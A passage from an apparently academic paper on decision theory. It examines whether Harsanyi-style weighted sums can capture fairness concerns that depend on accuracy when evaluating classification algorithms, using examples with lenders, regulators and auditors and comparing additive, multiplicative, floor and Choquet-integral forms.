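The interaction that the logarithm removed returns under uncertainty. We can show this by rebuilding the coin-toss lotteries from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem with the lender's four models. "Together" gives either P, which scores high on both measures, or S, which scores low on both. "Apart" gives either Q or R. As before, the two lotteries give the same chances of a high or low score on each measure, so anyone who cares about only one measure is indifferent between them.

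| Evaluator | P | Q | R | S | Together | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Regulator | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Auditor, product | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Auditor, logarithm | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The expected value of Together minus that of Apart is always half of (P − Q) − (R − S), the difference between what fairness adds at high accuracy and what it adds at low accuracy. In a sum these gains are equal, so anyone who uses a sum must be indifferent between the lotteries.

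The lender prefers Together because the model that meets the accuracy floor has the small gap. Under Apart, that model has the large gap, and the lender won't deploy the model with the small one. The regulator prefers Apart because the model that makes frequent errors has the small gap.

The two versions of the auditor's values agree about every known set of scores but disagree here. The product gives Together the higher expected value, 9 to 6, while the logarithm gives the lotteries equal expected values. Winterfeldt and Fischer explain that any increasing rescaling preserves the ranking under certainty, but someone who compares expected values can only multiply all the values by a positive number and add a constant. Taking logarithms changes the auditor's attitude to risk, so it describes a different evaluator. If a sum can represent preferences under risk, a sum can also represent them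 under certainty, but the reverse does not hold. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes a family of utility functions that rank known outcomes as a sum would, although many of them are not sums.

*The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* (Peter and Rey, 2022) uses lotteries of this kind to classify people's preferences. A person who always prefers to have the good results in separate outcomes is "correlation averse", and one who always prefers to have them in the same outcome is "correlation loving". A smooth utility function has a cross-derivative, the rate at which the value of a small gain on one measure changes as the other rises. It is negative or zero for a correlation-averse person, positive or zero for a correlation-loving one, and zero everywhere for a sum.

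Peter and Rey report that economists commonly assume people are correlation loving about wealth and health. Winterfeldt and Fischer expect the opposite in their example, where a coin toss determines whether someone gets a new Porsche or an old Volkswagen, and whether they get a large or a small sum of money. They think most people would prefer the better car to come with less money, to avoid the risk of getting the Volkswagen and little cash.

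The Volkswagen example also shows that a preference for Apart can have more than one explanation. Suppose the auditor, whose logarithmic values of 4, 2, 3 and 1 are a sum, becomes more cautious and uses their square roots. Together is then worth 1.50 and Apart about 1.57. The auditor now prefers Apart in order to avoid S, where both scores are bad, and does not believe that fairness matters more when accuracy is low. Choices between lotteries can therefore show that someone's utility is not a sum but leave the reason unclear. For the lender and the regulator the reason is clear, because each of them is indifferent to fairness at one level of accuracy even when all the scores are known.

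The accuracy levels in the lotteries have to lie on both sides of the threshold. Models with accuracies of −0.14 and −0.18 would both be usable, so a lender asked only about those levels might well be indifferent between the two lotteries, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that a sum fits. Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend trying three or four evenly spaced levels of each measure and checking the combinations.

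They also describe when a single pair of lotteries is enough. The evaluator must rank gambles on accuracy the same way at every level of fairness, and gambles on fairness the same way at every level of accuracy. One number, k, then describes the whole interaction. It is positive when the two measures complement each other, negative when one can substitute for the other, and zero when the utility is a sum. The auditor who multiplies meets this requirement, with a positive k. The lender does not, because it considers all gambles on fairness equally good at an accuracy of −0.24 but not at −0.16.

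### Additive independence and condition D

The two-lottery test is the basis of a classical theorem. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles and proved that the utility function is then a sum. The proof does not assume that utility is continuous, so it also covers someone whose utility jumps at a threshold. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later included the result in their standard textbook on decisions with several objectives.

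Preferences are additively independent if they depend only on the probabilities of the scores on each measure separately, and not on which scores occur together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state the theorem that the utility function is a sum if and only if preferences are additively independent.

Their example is an agent who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy but not wealthy, 1 to being wealthy but not healthy, and 0 to being neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the agent has an even chance of having both or neither, it is 2.5. The chances of being healthy and of being wealthy are each one half in both gambles, but the agent prefers the second, in which neither health nor wealth occurs without the other.

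One direction of the theorem holds because the expected value of a sum is the expected accuracy utility plus the expected fairness utility, and each of these depends only on the chances for its own measure. For the other direction, the earlier coin-toss argument applies to S and any other measure vector. If the evaluator is indifferent, the value of that vector equals the sum of the values of two mixed vectors, minus the value of S. One mixed vector takes only its fairness from S, so its value varies only with accuracy, and the other takes only its accuracy from S, so its value varies only with fairness. The overall value is therefore a sum.

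When each utility in Kinney's condition D depends on a single measure, D implies additive independence, because lotteries with the same probabilities on each measure also have the same expected utility on each measure. D alone therefore rules out the preferences of the lender, the regulator and the auditor who multiplies.

D also requires indifference in cases that additive independence leaves open. When fairness is fixed, it treats a guaranteed accuracy score and a gamble on accuracy as equally good overall if they have the same expected accuracy utility. Someone who objects only to this requirement could still use a sum with differently shaped utilities. But a sum cannot express a fairness concern that depends on accuracy, because it ignores which accuracy and fairness scores occur together.

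The absence of interactions therefore follows from D unless at least one of the utilities depends on more than one measure, though Kinney treats it as only a simplifying assumption.

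## Does a utility function over all the measures at once solve the problem?

Kinney replies to the worry about interactions by pointing out that Proposition 1 holds for any set of real-valued functions on measure vectors. The set could therefore include a function that depends on accuracy and fairness together, as well as single-measure utilities. Condition D would then require indifference only between lotteries that tie on every function in the larger set.

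The reply is mathematically correct, and the lender's four models show how it works. The accuracy and fairness utilities are each 1 for high and 0 for low. A third utility, the product of the two, is 1 for P and 0 for Q, R and S. The values of the lender, the regulator and the auditor who multiplies can each be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of these three utilities.

| Evaluator | Constant | Accuracy weight | Fairness weight | Product weight | P, Q, R, S |
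|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10, 6, 1, 1 |
| Regulator | 1 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 10, 10, 6, 1 |
| Auditor | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16, 4, 8, 2 |

The coin-toss lotteries Together (P or S) and Apart (Q or R) still tie on accuracy and fairness. But the product has an expected value of 0.5 under Together and 0 under Apart, so D no longer requires indifference. The lender can prefer Together by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the regulator can prefer Apart by 2.5.

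The overall value is still a weighted sum, but it is no longer separable, because one of the summed utilities depends on both measures. If the set includes a suitable function, Kinney's argument allows fairness to matter only at some levels of accuracy, but it then has the problem of allowing a great deal else as well.

### How much does condition D still require?

The more utilities we add to the set, the fewer pairs of lotteries tie on all of them, and the less D constrains the evaluator. With the four models and the product term, D does not constrain the evaluator at all. The expected product is the probability of P, the expected accuracy utility is the probability of P or Q, and the expected fairness utility is the probability of P or R. Two lotteries that agree on all three must give each model the same probability, so they are the same lottery, and D requires only that the evaluator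 be indifferent between a lottery and itself.

As a result, the theorem fits any values for the four models. For example, someone who assigns 0 to P, 3 to Q, 7 to R and 2 to S ranks P last, even though it is the most accurate and fairest model. A constant of 2 and weights of 1, 5 and −8 reproduce these values.

In the extreme case, the set contains the overall value itself. Two lotteries that tie on every utility in the set then also tie on the overall value, so nobody can violate D. The theorem's conclusion is also trivially satisfied, by giving the overall value a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Even someone who judges each algorithm by the lower of its two utilities has a "weighted sum" in this sense.

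A large set also makes it harder to read the weights as the importance of each measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state that the weights are unique only if no utility in the set is a constant plus a weighted sum of the others. To adapt one of their examples to algorithms, suppose the set contains an accuracy utility, a fairness utility and a third utility equal to twice their sum, and the evaluator's overall value equals the third. The weights could be 0, 0 and 1, or 4, 4 and −1, or −1, −1 and 1.5. All three versions give every algorithm the same value, so the weight of −1 on accuracy does not mean the evaluator dislikes accuracy.

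The product term avoids that problem, but it makes the weight on fairness depend on where the accuracy scale starts. Suppose we add 1 to the accuracy utility, so that it is 2 for high accuracy and 1 for low. In a sum of single-measure utilities, this would change only the constant. Here it also changes the product, and to keep the lender's values at 10, 6, 1 and 1, the weight on fairness has to fall from 0 to −4. Yet the lender's preferences are the same as before, and they never favor a less fair model over an equally accurate fairer one. People who want to debate the right weight for fairness would therefore first have to agree on a starting point for the accuracy scale.

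### Do the imagined agents still support D?

Kinney's case for D relies on imagined agents who each care about a single measure. An agent who cared only about the product term would value P and be indifferent among Q, R and S. That agent cares about a combination of two measures, but its outlook is still narrow because it gives no credit for accuracy without fairness, so Kinney could perhaps still call it myopic. But if the set contains the overall value, one of the agents has the same outlook as the evaluator, and Kinney can't dismiss that agent's interests as myopic.

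The appeal to equal consideration also becomes awkward, because the regulator gives the product a weight of −5, so an algorithm loses value by satisfying the product agent. The regulator could replace this agent with one who values fairness only when accuracy is low, and who therefore has a utility of 1 for R and 0 for the other models. The regulator's value for each model is then 1 plus 9 times the accuracy utility plus 5 times the new utility, and no weight is negative. But to choose between the two agents, the regulator must already know how fairness should depend on accuracy.

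A similar problem affects Pareto principles about real people. In an example from *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. One is Ms Smith, who has already arrived, and the other is Ms Jones, who is late, but the doctor does not know which is which. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being and half a dose gives 4.

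If the doctor treats whoever arrives first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected well-being of 5, compared with 4 if the doctor splits the dose, so treating the first arrival is better for both. But under the same policy Ms Smith gets 10 and Ms Jones gets 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones. Whether one policy is better for everyone depends on how the doctor lists the same two people.

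The paper rejects declaring one list correct, because that would be a moral choice and the principle was supposed to need only a concern for each person's prospects. It favors counting a policy as better for everyone only if it is better under every suitable list. Kinney cannot adopt this solution, because if D required indifference only between lotteries that tie under every possible set of utilities, it would never apply to two different lotteries. There is always some function whose expected value differs between them. Someone therefore has to choose the set, which is partly a moral choice.

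### Redescribing what is chosen

Philosophers of decision theory have debated a similar way of protecting an axiom. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest. The guest takes the middle-sized piece when offered three pieces of cake, but takes the smallest when offered only the two smaller pieces. This violates a basic consistency rule that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when some of the other options are removed.

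We can defend the guest by describing the options as "the largest piece", "the second-largest piece" and so on, or by including what is left for the other person. If the description includes what is left, neither menu contains the other, so the rule doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin object that this saves the rule only trivially. Adding the product term to the set of utilities trivializes D in the same way when there are only four models.

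The philosopher John Broome used redescription but wanted to limit it. In one of his examples, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular. They stop being circular if staying home when the alternative is Rome is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is mountaineering, perhaps because only the second is cowardly. But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, nobody's preferences are ever circular, and the rule against circular preferences rules nothing out. Broome therefore treated outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

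Broome also used the device to defend adding up people's goods. Inequality looks like an interaction, because how bad it is for one person to have little seems to depend on how much others have. Broome counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, which makes it part of that person's own good, so a sum over people can include it. The equivalent for algorithms is the lender's revised fairness measure, which equals 0 for every model below the accuracy floor. In reply, Kinney puts the condition into the set of utilities instead of the measure.

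Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, sees no need for limits. Schwarz treats expected utility theory as a general account of how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, so any behavior should be able to fit it. Suppose someone prefers one outcome to another although rationality requires indifference. Under Broome's rule, the utility function must assign both outcomes the same utility, so choosing the preferred one violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that the person acts sensibly on an irrational desire.

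An evaluator could take the same view of the weighted sum, as a format that can hold any concern. But Kinney wants the sum to be more than a format, and the claim that the addition itself is beyond debate has little force if every possible overall value counts as a sum. A rule like Broome's would give the claim more force by admitting an interaction to the set only if someone could have a good reason to care about it. The lender's interaction might pass, because a gap in a model that nobody uses affects no applicants. Caring about fairness only when the third decimal of the Brier score is even would fail. Schwarz's objection is less of a problem here, because Kinney asks which concerns ought to count in evaluating an algorithm, and a description of someone's actual preferences can still include unreasonable ones.

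### What a fixed set still rules out

The best defense of Kinney is that D restricts the overall values an evaluator can assign once the evaluator has settled on a limited set of utilities and given reasons for it. Suppose three accuracy levels have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and fairness has a utility of 0 for a large gap and 1 for a small one. The set contains the accuracy utility, the fairness utility and their product. If narrowing the gap adds 1 to the overall value at low accuracy and 5 at high accuracy, then under D it must add 3 at middle accuracy.

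Two lotteries show why. In both, accuracy has a 25% chance of being low, a 50% chance of being in the middle and a 25% chance of being high.

| | Middle accuracy (50%) | Low accuracy (25%) | High accuracy (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Small gap | Large gap | Large gap |
| Second lottery | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |

The expected accuracy utility and the expected fairness utility are both 0.5 in each lottery. The expected product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the first and 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 in the second, so D requires indifference between them. An evaluator for whom closing the gap adds only 1 at middle accuracy would gain 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the small gaps in the first lottery and 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.5 from those in the second. This evaluator prefers the second lottery and so violates D.

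That evaluator could add another utility that takes effect only at high accuracy, but would then have to explain what concern it represents. So the theorem can still constrain an evaluation. People have to list their concerns, including any interactions, and cannot introduce another interaction when they combine the list into one number.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the list of utility functions. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, classifies it as a "single-profile" result, meaning that it concerns one given set of utilities. Kinney's division between what is and is not open to debate therefore needs to change, because people have to debate which functions belong in the set as well as their weights and shapes. The lender and the regulator's disagreement about whether and when accuracy affects the importance of fairness is a disagreement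 about which functions to include.

### What did Harsanyi's theorem show?

An older dispute about Harsanyi's theorem also concerned what the utilities in the sum are. Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen replied that it established "only linearity". The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent choices between lotteries, and Sen thought the theorem had not shown that the total was a sum of well-being in any sense independent of those choices.

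Weymark made the related point that we need not represent a person's ranking of lotteries by expected utility. We could, for example, cube each utility, which would keep every ranking the same, but the overall value would no longer be a weighted sum of the numbers assigned to people.

Harsanyi found Sen's complaint hard to understand. He asked why anyone would refuse to call people's lottery-based utilities welfare if a policy maker always maximizes a weighted sum of them. Greaves defends this response. On her account, earlier talk of well-being left it partly open how to compare the sizes of gains, for example whether one improvement is twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the idea of well-being precise, and could then ask whether utilitarianism was true in that sense.

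Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently, by starting from a measure of well-being that does not depend on lotteries. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, and they assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, including that people's levels of well-being can vary independently enough of each other, they prove that each person's well-being must match that person's lottery-based utility, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

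Utilities for accuracy and fairness may meet that assumption, but their product can't vary independently, because it is fixed once the other two are. This matters when an evaluator ranks known scores by a + f + af, where a and f are positive utilities for accuracy and fairness. Adding 1 gives (1 + a) × (1 + f), and taking the log gives log(1 + a) + log(1 + f), which ranks the scores in the same order but has no interaction. The two versions lead to different choices between lotteries, and both satisfy D with the product in the set, provided the accuracy and fairness utilities take the matching form. An interaction in a formula for known scores therefore does not show whether the evaluator's preferences under risk include one.

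### Interactions depend on the choice of measures

Kinney's own fairness measure is −|e₁ − e₂|, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates for two groups. It already contains an interaction if we describe algorithms differently. Suppose each rate can be 10% or 30%.

| | e₂ = 10% | e₂ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ = 10% | 0 | −0.20 |
| e₁ = 30% | −0.20 | 0 |

Reducing one group's error rate, e₁, from 30% to 10% raises the fairness score by 0.20 when the other group's rate, e₂, is 10%, and lowers it by 0.20 when e₂ is 30%. Because the same change can raise or lower the score, no rescaling can turn the score into a sum of one function of e₁ and another of e₂. An evaluator who adds a utility for overall accuracy to a utility for the gap can therefore satisfy D when the measures are overall accuracy and the gap, but violate it when they are the two group error rates.

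Suppose two groups are equally large, and an evaluator adds the overall error rate to half the gap between the groups' error rates, with a lower total being better. If the groups' error rates are 10% and 30%, the total is 20% + 10% = 30%, which is the error rate of the worse-off group. The total equals the higher error rate for any pair of rates. The evaluator's rule is therefore a weighted sum when written in terms of overall error and the gap, but when written in terms of the two groups' error rates, it depends only on the higher one.

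The same contrast occurs in ethics. Egalitarians, in the relevant sense, think that inequality between people is bad in itself. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, notes that both views favor equality, but only the prioritarian value is a sum of separate values for each person. He describes two alternatives that a prioritarian must regard as equally good, while an egalitarian must prefer one of them.

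Error rates can separate the two views in the same way. Suppose that in one lottery, a coin toss gives both groups an error rate of 10% or both a rate of 30%. In a second lottery, the coin decides which group has 10% and which has 30%. Each group faces the same chances in both lotteries. Someone who adds up the squares of the error rates gives extra weight to the group with more errors, as a prioritarian would, and gets an expected total of 0.10 in each lottery. Someone who also counts the gap prefers the first lottery, because the groups always have the same rate. An evaluator who wants to avoid interactions between groups could therefore use the squares, but would no longer be measuring the gap.

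### Facts missing from the vector

However many functions the set contains, they depend only on the measure vector. Suppose two algorithms each classify 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The first is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and the second is right about 80% of group A and 90% of group B. Both have an overall accuracy of 85% and a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups. If fairness is measured as the negated gap, both have the accuracy-fairness vector (0.85, −0.10).

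Any function of the vector gives the two algorithms the same value, however it combines accuracy and fairness. Many people would still distinguish between them, for instance because group B has faced discrimination and they think further errors against it are worse. The same problem arises in Kinney's COMPAS example, where swapping the average risks for Black and other defendants would leave the fairness score of −0.145 unchanged. Kinney reports in the text which group was worse off, but the vector doesn't include that fact.

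*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that Sen compared ethical theories by how much information they need, and we can compare measure vectors in the same way. A signed gap, group A's accuracy minus group B's, would show which group is worse off. But it would not meet Kinney's requirement that a higher score is always better, since a large gap in either direction may be bad. We could meet the requirement by using two measures, one for each group, that equal minus the amount by which that group's accuracy falls short of the other's, or 0 if it does not fall short. An evaluator could then give group B's measure twice the weight of group A's, and no interaction would be necessary.

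Some interactions between accuracy and fairness may also arise because the vector lacks a measure. The regulator ignored a false negative gap of 100 percentage points because it concerned only ten creditworthy applicants. A gap of 30 points in a group with 300 creditworthy applicants would mean 90 more wrongful refusals than at the other group's error rate. If the vector included this number, the regulator might be content to add separate utilities for it and for accuracy. The lender might be too, if the number were 0 for a model that nobody deploys. But this measure would count the people harmed, so a very unfair algorithm could get a perfect score simply because few people were exposed to it.

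## What forms can a conditional fairness concern take?

An evaluator who wants fairness to depend on accuracy still needs a formula. In the formulas here, a is the utility of an algorithm's accuracy score and f is the utility of its fairness score. Both run from 0 for the worst score under consideration to 1 for the best. Many of the candidates have the same structure:

overall value = g(a) + h(a) × f

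The first term, g(a), is the overall value of an algorithm with accuracy a and the worst fairness score. The multiplier h(a) is how much the overall value rises when fairness goes from worst to best at that accuracy. In a sum of single-measure utilities, h is the same at every accuracy. For the lender, h is zero at low accuracy and positive at high accuracy, and for the regulator it is the other way round.

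Keeney (1971) proves in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* that this structure follows if the evaluator's attitude to gambles on fairness is the same at every level of accuracy. Such an evaluator may care more about fairness as accuracy rises, without becoming more or less cautious about gambles on it.

### A product term

The simplest multiplier that varies is a straight line. It results when the evaluator's attitude to gambles on accuracy is also the same at every level of fairness, a pair of conditions that Keeney calls mutual utility independence. With the overall value running from 0 to 1, Keeney's theorem then gives

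overall value = ka × a + kf × f + (1 − ka − kf) × a × f

Utilities that rank gambles the same way can differ only in unit and zero point, so the overall value is linear in a when fairness is fixed and linear in f when accuracy is fixed. It is therefore fully determined by its values at the four extremes, which are 0 when both scores are worst, ka when only accuracy is best, kf when only fairness is best, and 1 when both are best.

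To find ka, an evaluator can compare an algorithm that is certain to have the best accuracy and the worst fairness with a lottery. The lottery gives either the best scores on both measures or the worst scores on both. The value of ka is the chance of the best scores at which the evaluator considers the two options equally good. A similar comparison gives kf.

Going from worst to best fairness adds kf at the lowest accuracy and 1 − ka at the highest. If kf = 0, fairness is irrelevant at the lowest accuracy and matters steadily more as accuracy rises, which suits a milder version of the lender. If ka = 1, fairness is irrelevant at the highest accuracy, which suits a milder version of the regulator. In both cases fairness is completely irrelevant only at that one extreme, so the formula cannot represent the lender's disregard for the gap in every model below −0.20.

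Strictly speaking, these are limiting cases of Keeney's condition. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) requires the multiplier to be positive everywhere, but here it reaches zero at one end.

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes applying the two-measure theorem with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had no formal scientific training. The two measures were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock and the percentage of blood that passed its legal limit of 21 days unused. Keeney checked that the nurse's preferences met the independence conditions and obtained a utility function that seemed to represent those preferences reasonably well.

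### An accuracy floor

To ignore fairness throughout a range of accuracy, the multiplier has to be flat at zero over that range. With a floor at accuracy t and a weight w on accuracy, the lender's rule is

overall value = w × a, if a is below t

overall value = w × a + (1 − w) × f, if a is at least t

The regulator should give every algorithm above the threshold full credit for fairness, so that its value is w × a + (1 − w) whatever its gap. If the regulator swapped the two lines instead, the fairness term would disappear above the threshold, and a fair algorithm would lose value by becoming accurate enough to cross it. With w = 0.5 and f = 0.8, crossing the threshold would lower the algorithm's value by 0.4.

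The lender's rule has a jump of the same size in the other direction. A model with f = 0.8 gains 0.4 in value when its accuracy reaches the floor, so a tiny error in measuring accuracy near the floor can greatly change the model's value.

The jump also affects which risks the lender should take. Let the floor be 0.5 and w be 0.5, and compare a certain accuracy of 0.45 with an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6. If fairness is at its worst, the certain accuracy is worth 0.225 and the gamble 0.20, so the lender should refuse the gamble. If fairness is at its best, the certain accuracy is still worth 0.225, but the gamble is worth 0.45 because it may raise accuracy above the floor. Whether the lender should gamble on accuracy depends on fairness, which violates mutual utility independence.

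Keeney suggests that when the independence conditions don't hold across the whole range of scores, an analyst may be able to split the range into regions and use a different additive or multiplicative function in each. The lender's rule is a simple case, with one additive function below the floor and another above it.

A smooth version replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve:

h(a) = (1 − w) / (1 + e^(−(a − t)/c))

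The constant c sets how gradual the change is. With t = 0.5 and c = 0.05, fairness has 12% of its full weight at an accuracy of 0.4, half at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Fairness always counts a little on this curve. A lender who wants no jump but wants fairness to count for nothing below the floor can use a ramp, which stays at zero up to t and then rises in a straight line.

### Strict priority

Under a strict priority rule, the evaluator ranks algorithms by accuracy and uses fairness only to break ties, or the reverse. No continuous utility function represents such a ranking. If accuracy has priority, the fairer of two equally accurate algorithms must have the higher value. But any improvement in the less fair one's accuracy, however small, must raise its value above the other's. Its value would therefore have to jump at every level of accuracy.

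Allowing jumps does not help if accuracy can take any value in a range. Each accuracy level would need its own interval of overall values, from the value at the worst fairness to the value at the best, and these intervals could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions to give each accuracy level a different one.

Reported scores are rounded, however, so a sum of single-measure utilities can represent strict priority for accuracy. If accuracy utilities differ by at least 0.001 whenever they differ at all, a + 0.0009 × f ranks the algorithms correctly. Strict priority for accuracy is therefore not a conditional fairness concern, since the fairer of two equally accurate algorithms is better at every level of accuracy.

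A priority rule becomes conditional if its first priority is to reach an accuracy floor. The evaluator could rank algorithms below the floor by accuracy alone and those above it by fairness alone, and place every algorithm above the floor ahead of every algorithm below it. If a is accuracy, f is fairness and t is the floor, an algorithm's overall value would be a below the floor and t + (1 − t) × f above it.

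### The Choquet integral

Decision analysts often represent interactions with the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of measures as well as to single ones. For two measures it is

overall value = p × a + q × f + (1 − p − q) × min(a, f)

where min(a, f) is the lower of the two utilities. *A new Ordinal Regression procedure for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2023) gives the version for many measures, with a weight on each measure and on the lower score of each pair.

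The weight p is the value of the best accuracy with the worst fairness, and q is the value of the opposite combination. The last weight, 1 − p − q, is how much more the two best scores are worth together than separately. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls the measures complementary when this weight is positive. If it is zero, the formula is a weighted sum. If it is negative, each measure can partly substitute for the other. The formula reduces to the lower of the two utilities when p = q = 0 and to the higher when p = q = 1.

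The formula amounts to two weighted averages. When accuracy has the higher utility, the overall value is p × a + (1 − p) × f. When fairness has the higher utility, it is (1 − q) × a + q × f. An evaluator with q = 0 values additional fairness only until its utility reaches that of accuracy. Accuracy then acts as a veto, because the overall value can never exceed a. An evaluator with p = 1 values additional fairness only once its utility exceeds that of accuracy, and the overall value can never fall below a. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) lists such "veto and favour criteria" among the kinds of statements that analysts can turn into linear constraints on the weights.

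Whether fairness counts here depends on its level relative to accuracy, so there is no fixed floor. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) uses a level-dependent version, in which the weights can differ between intervals of the scale. A lender could give accuracy all the weight in the lower interval and, in the upper one, count fairness only up to the level that accuracy reaches. Fairness would then add nothing while accuracy is below the floor where the upper interval begins, and the overall score would not jump when accuracy crosses it.

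### What the forms imply for one pair of algorithms

Algorithms M and N both have an accuracy utility of 0.4. M has a fairness utility of 0.2 and N has 0.7. The table shows how much more N is worth than M, and how much more it would be worth if both had an accuracy utility of 0.8.

| Form | N minus M at accuracy 0.4 | N minus M at accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 |
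| Product term, ka = 0.5, kf = 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Product term, ka = 1, kf = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Floor at 0.5, w = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Smooth floor at 0.5, w = 0.5, c = 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Choquet, p = 0.5, q = 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Choquet, p = 1, q = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |

Strict priority for accuracy also favors N at both levels, but any gain in accuracy for M would reverse the verdict.

N is better by 0.10 at the lower accuracy under both the product term with kf = 0 and the Choquet integral with q = 0, but for different reasons. If N's fairness rose further, from 0.7 to 0.9, the product form would add another 0.04. The Choquet integral would add nothing, because N's fairness already exceeds its accuracy. Evaluators can choose between the two forms by asking whether they would still value that improvement.

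### Why "the weight of fairness" needs an accuracy level

In the earlier lender example, moving the zero point of the accuracy utility changed the lender's weight on fairness. An evaluator can also change the weight on fairness just by shortening a list of candidates.

Suppose the accuracy utility rises linearly from 0 at a negated Brier score of −0.25 to 1 at −0.05, and the evaluator has ka = 0.5 and kf = 0. The evaluator then drops every algorithm scoring below −0.15 and rescales so that the accuracy utility is 0 at −0.15 and the overall value again runs from 0 to 1. The weights on accuracy, fairness and their product are now one third each, so the weight on fairness has risen from zero even though the evaluator still ranks the remaining algorithms as before.

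In a sum, rescaling can also change the weights, but a weight of zero stays zero, and a given fairness gain is always worth the same gain in accuracy utility. With a product term, people have to name an accuracy level to discuss how much fairness matters. On the original scale, going from worst to best fairness is worth nothing when accuracy is −0.25, 0.25 when it is −0.15, and 0.50 when it is −0.05.

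A badly placed zero point can even make unfairness count in an algorithm's favor. If an evaluator assigns an accuracy utility of 0 to the logarithmic score of a constant 50% forecast, COMPAS gets a negative accuracy utility because it scores worse. With kf = 0 and a positive weight on the product, COMPAS's overall value would then rise if its fairness score got worse.

The evaluator could avoid this by setting the zero at the worst possible accuracy, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the evaluator would have to choose a cutoff and treat everything below it as 0. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that if a utility function has no upper or lower limit, the product form and its relatives either reverse some preferences or reduce to a sum.

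The Choquet integral is more sensitive to scale because it compares the two utilities directly. If an algorithm has an accuracy utility of 0.6 and a fairness utility of 0.5, fairness is its lower score. When the evaluator shortens the list as above, the accuracy utility becomes 0.2, making accuracy the lower score. Changing the weights cannot undo this. An evaluator therefore has to decide which accuracy score is as good as each fairness score before using the formula.

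### How many weights an evaluator must choose

Kinney cites a catalogue of 18 fairness metrics. A weighted sum of 18 measures needs 18 weights, and allowing every pair to interact adds 153 more. Giving every possible combination its own weight brings the total to 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143. Fixing the top value at 1 removes one weight from each total.

These counts hold for both kinds of formula. *RIGA* (2023) describes the Choquet integral as a weighted sum of the lowest score in each combination of measures, and *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) gives an equally large count for the version with products. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) describes computing all the weights as almost impossible, even for fairly few measures.

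Researchers have managed to include every interaction among three measures. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers' formula used three single-measure utilities and eight constants. They compared its predictions with each pilot's choices within forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

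An evaluator with more measures can drop the interactions that do not matter. For example, with 2 accuracy measures and 16 fairness measures, only 32 of the 153 pairs combine an accuracy measure with a fairness measure.

Keeney's multiplicative form needs only one weight per measure, as a sum does. If the weights add up to 1, the form is a sum. If they add up to less than 1, every pair of measures is complementary, and if they add up to more than 1, every pair is partly interchangeable. The form therefore can't represent an evaluator for whom two accuracy measures are partly interchangeable while accuracy and fairness are complementary.

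An evaluator with 18 accuracy and fairness measures can first combine the accuracy measures into one utility and the fairness measures into another, then apply the two-measure formula to the results. Keeney's theorem allows this if the two groups are mutually utility independent. If each group is combined by a sum, the whole formula has only one more free weight than a sum over all 18 measures.

### Finding the weights by asking questions

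Metric elicitation estimates the formula an evaluator uses to judge classifiers by asking the evaluator to compare pairs of them. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from linear to quadratic formulas. The procedure represents each classifier by its rates, the share of cases in each class that the classifier gets right. If the evaluator's formula is linear in these rates, a binary search using the evaluator's comparisons finds the relative weights.

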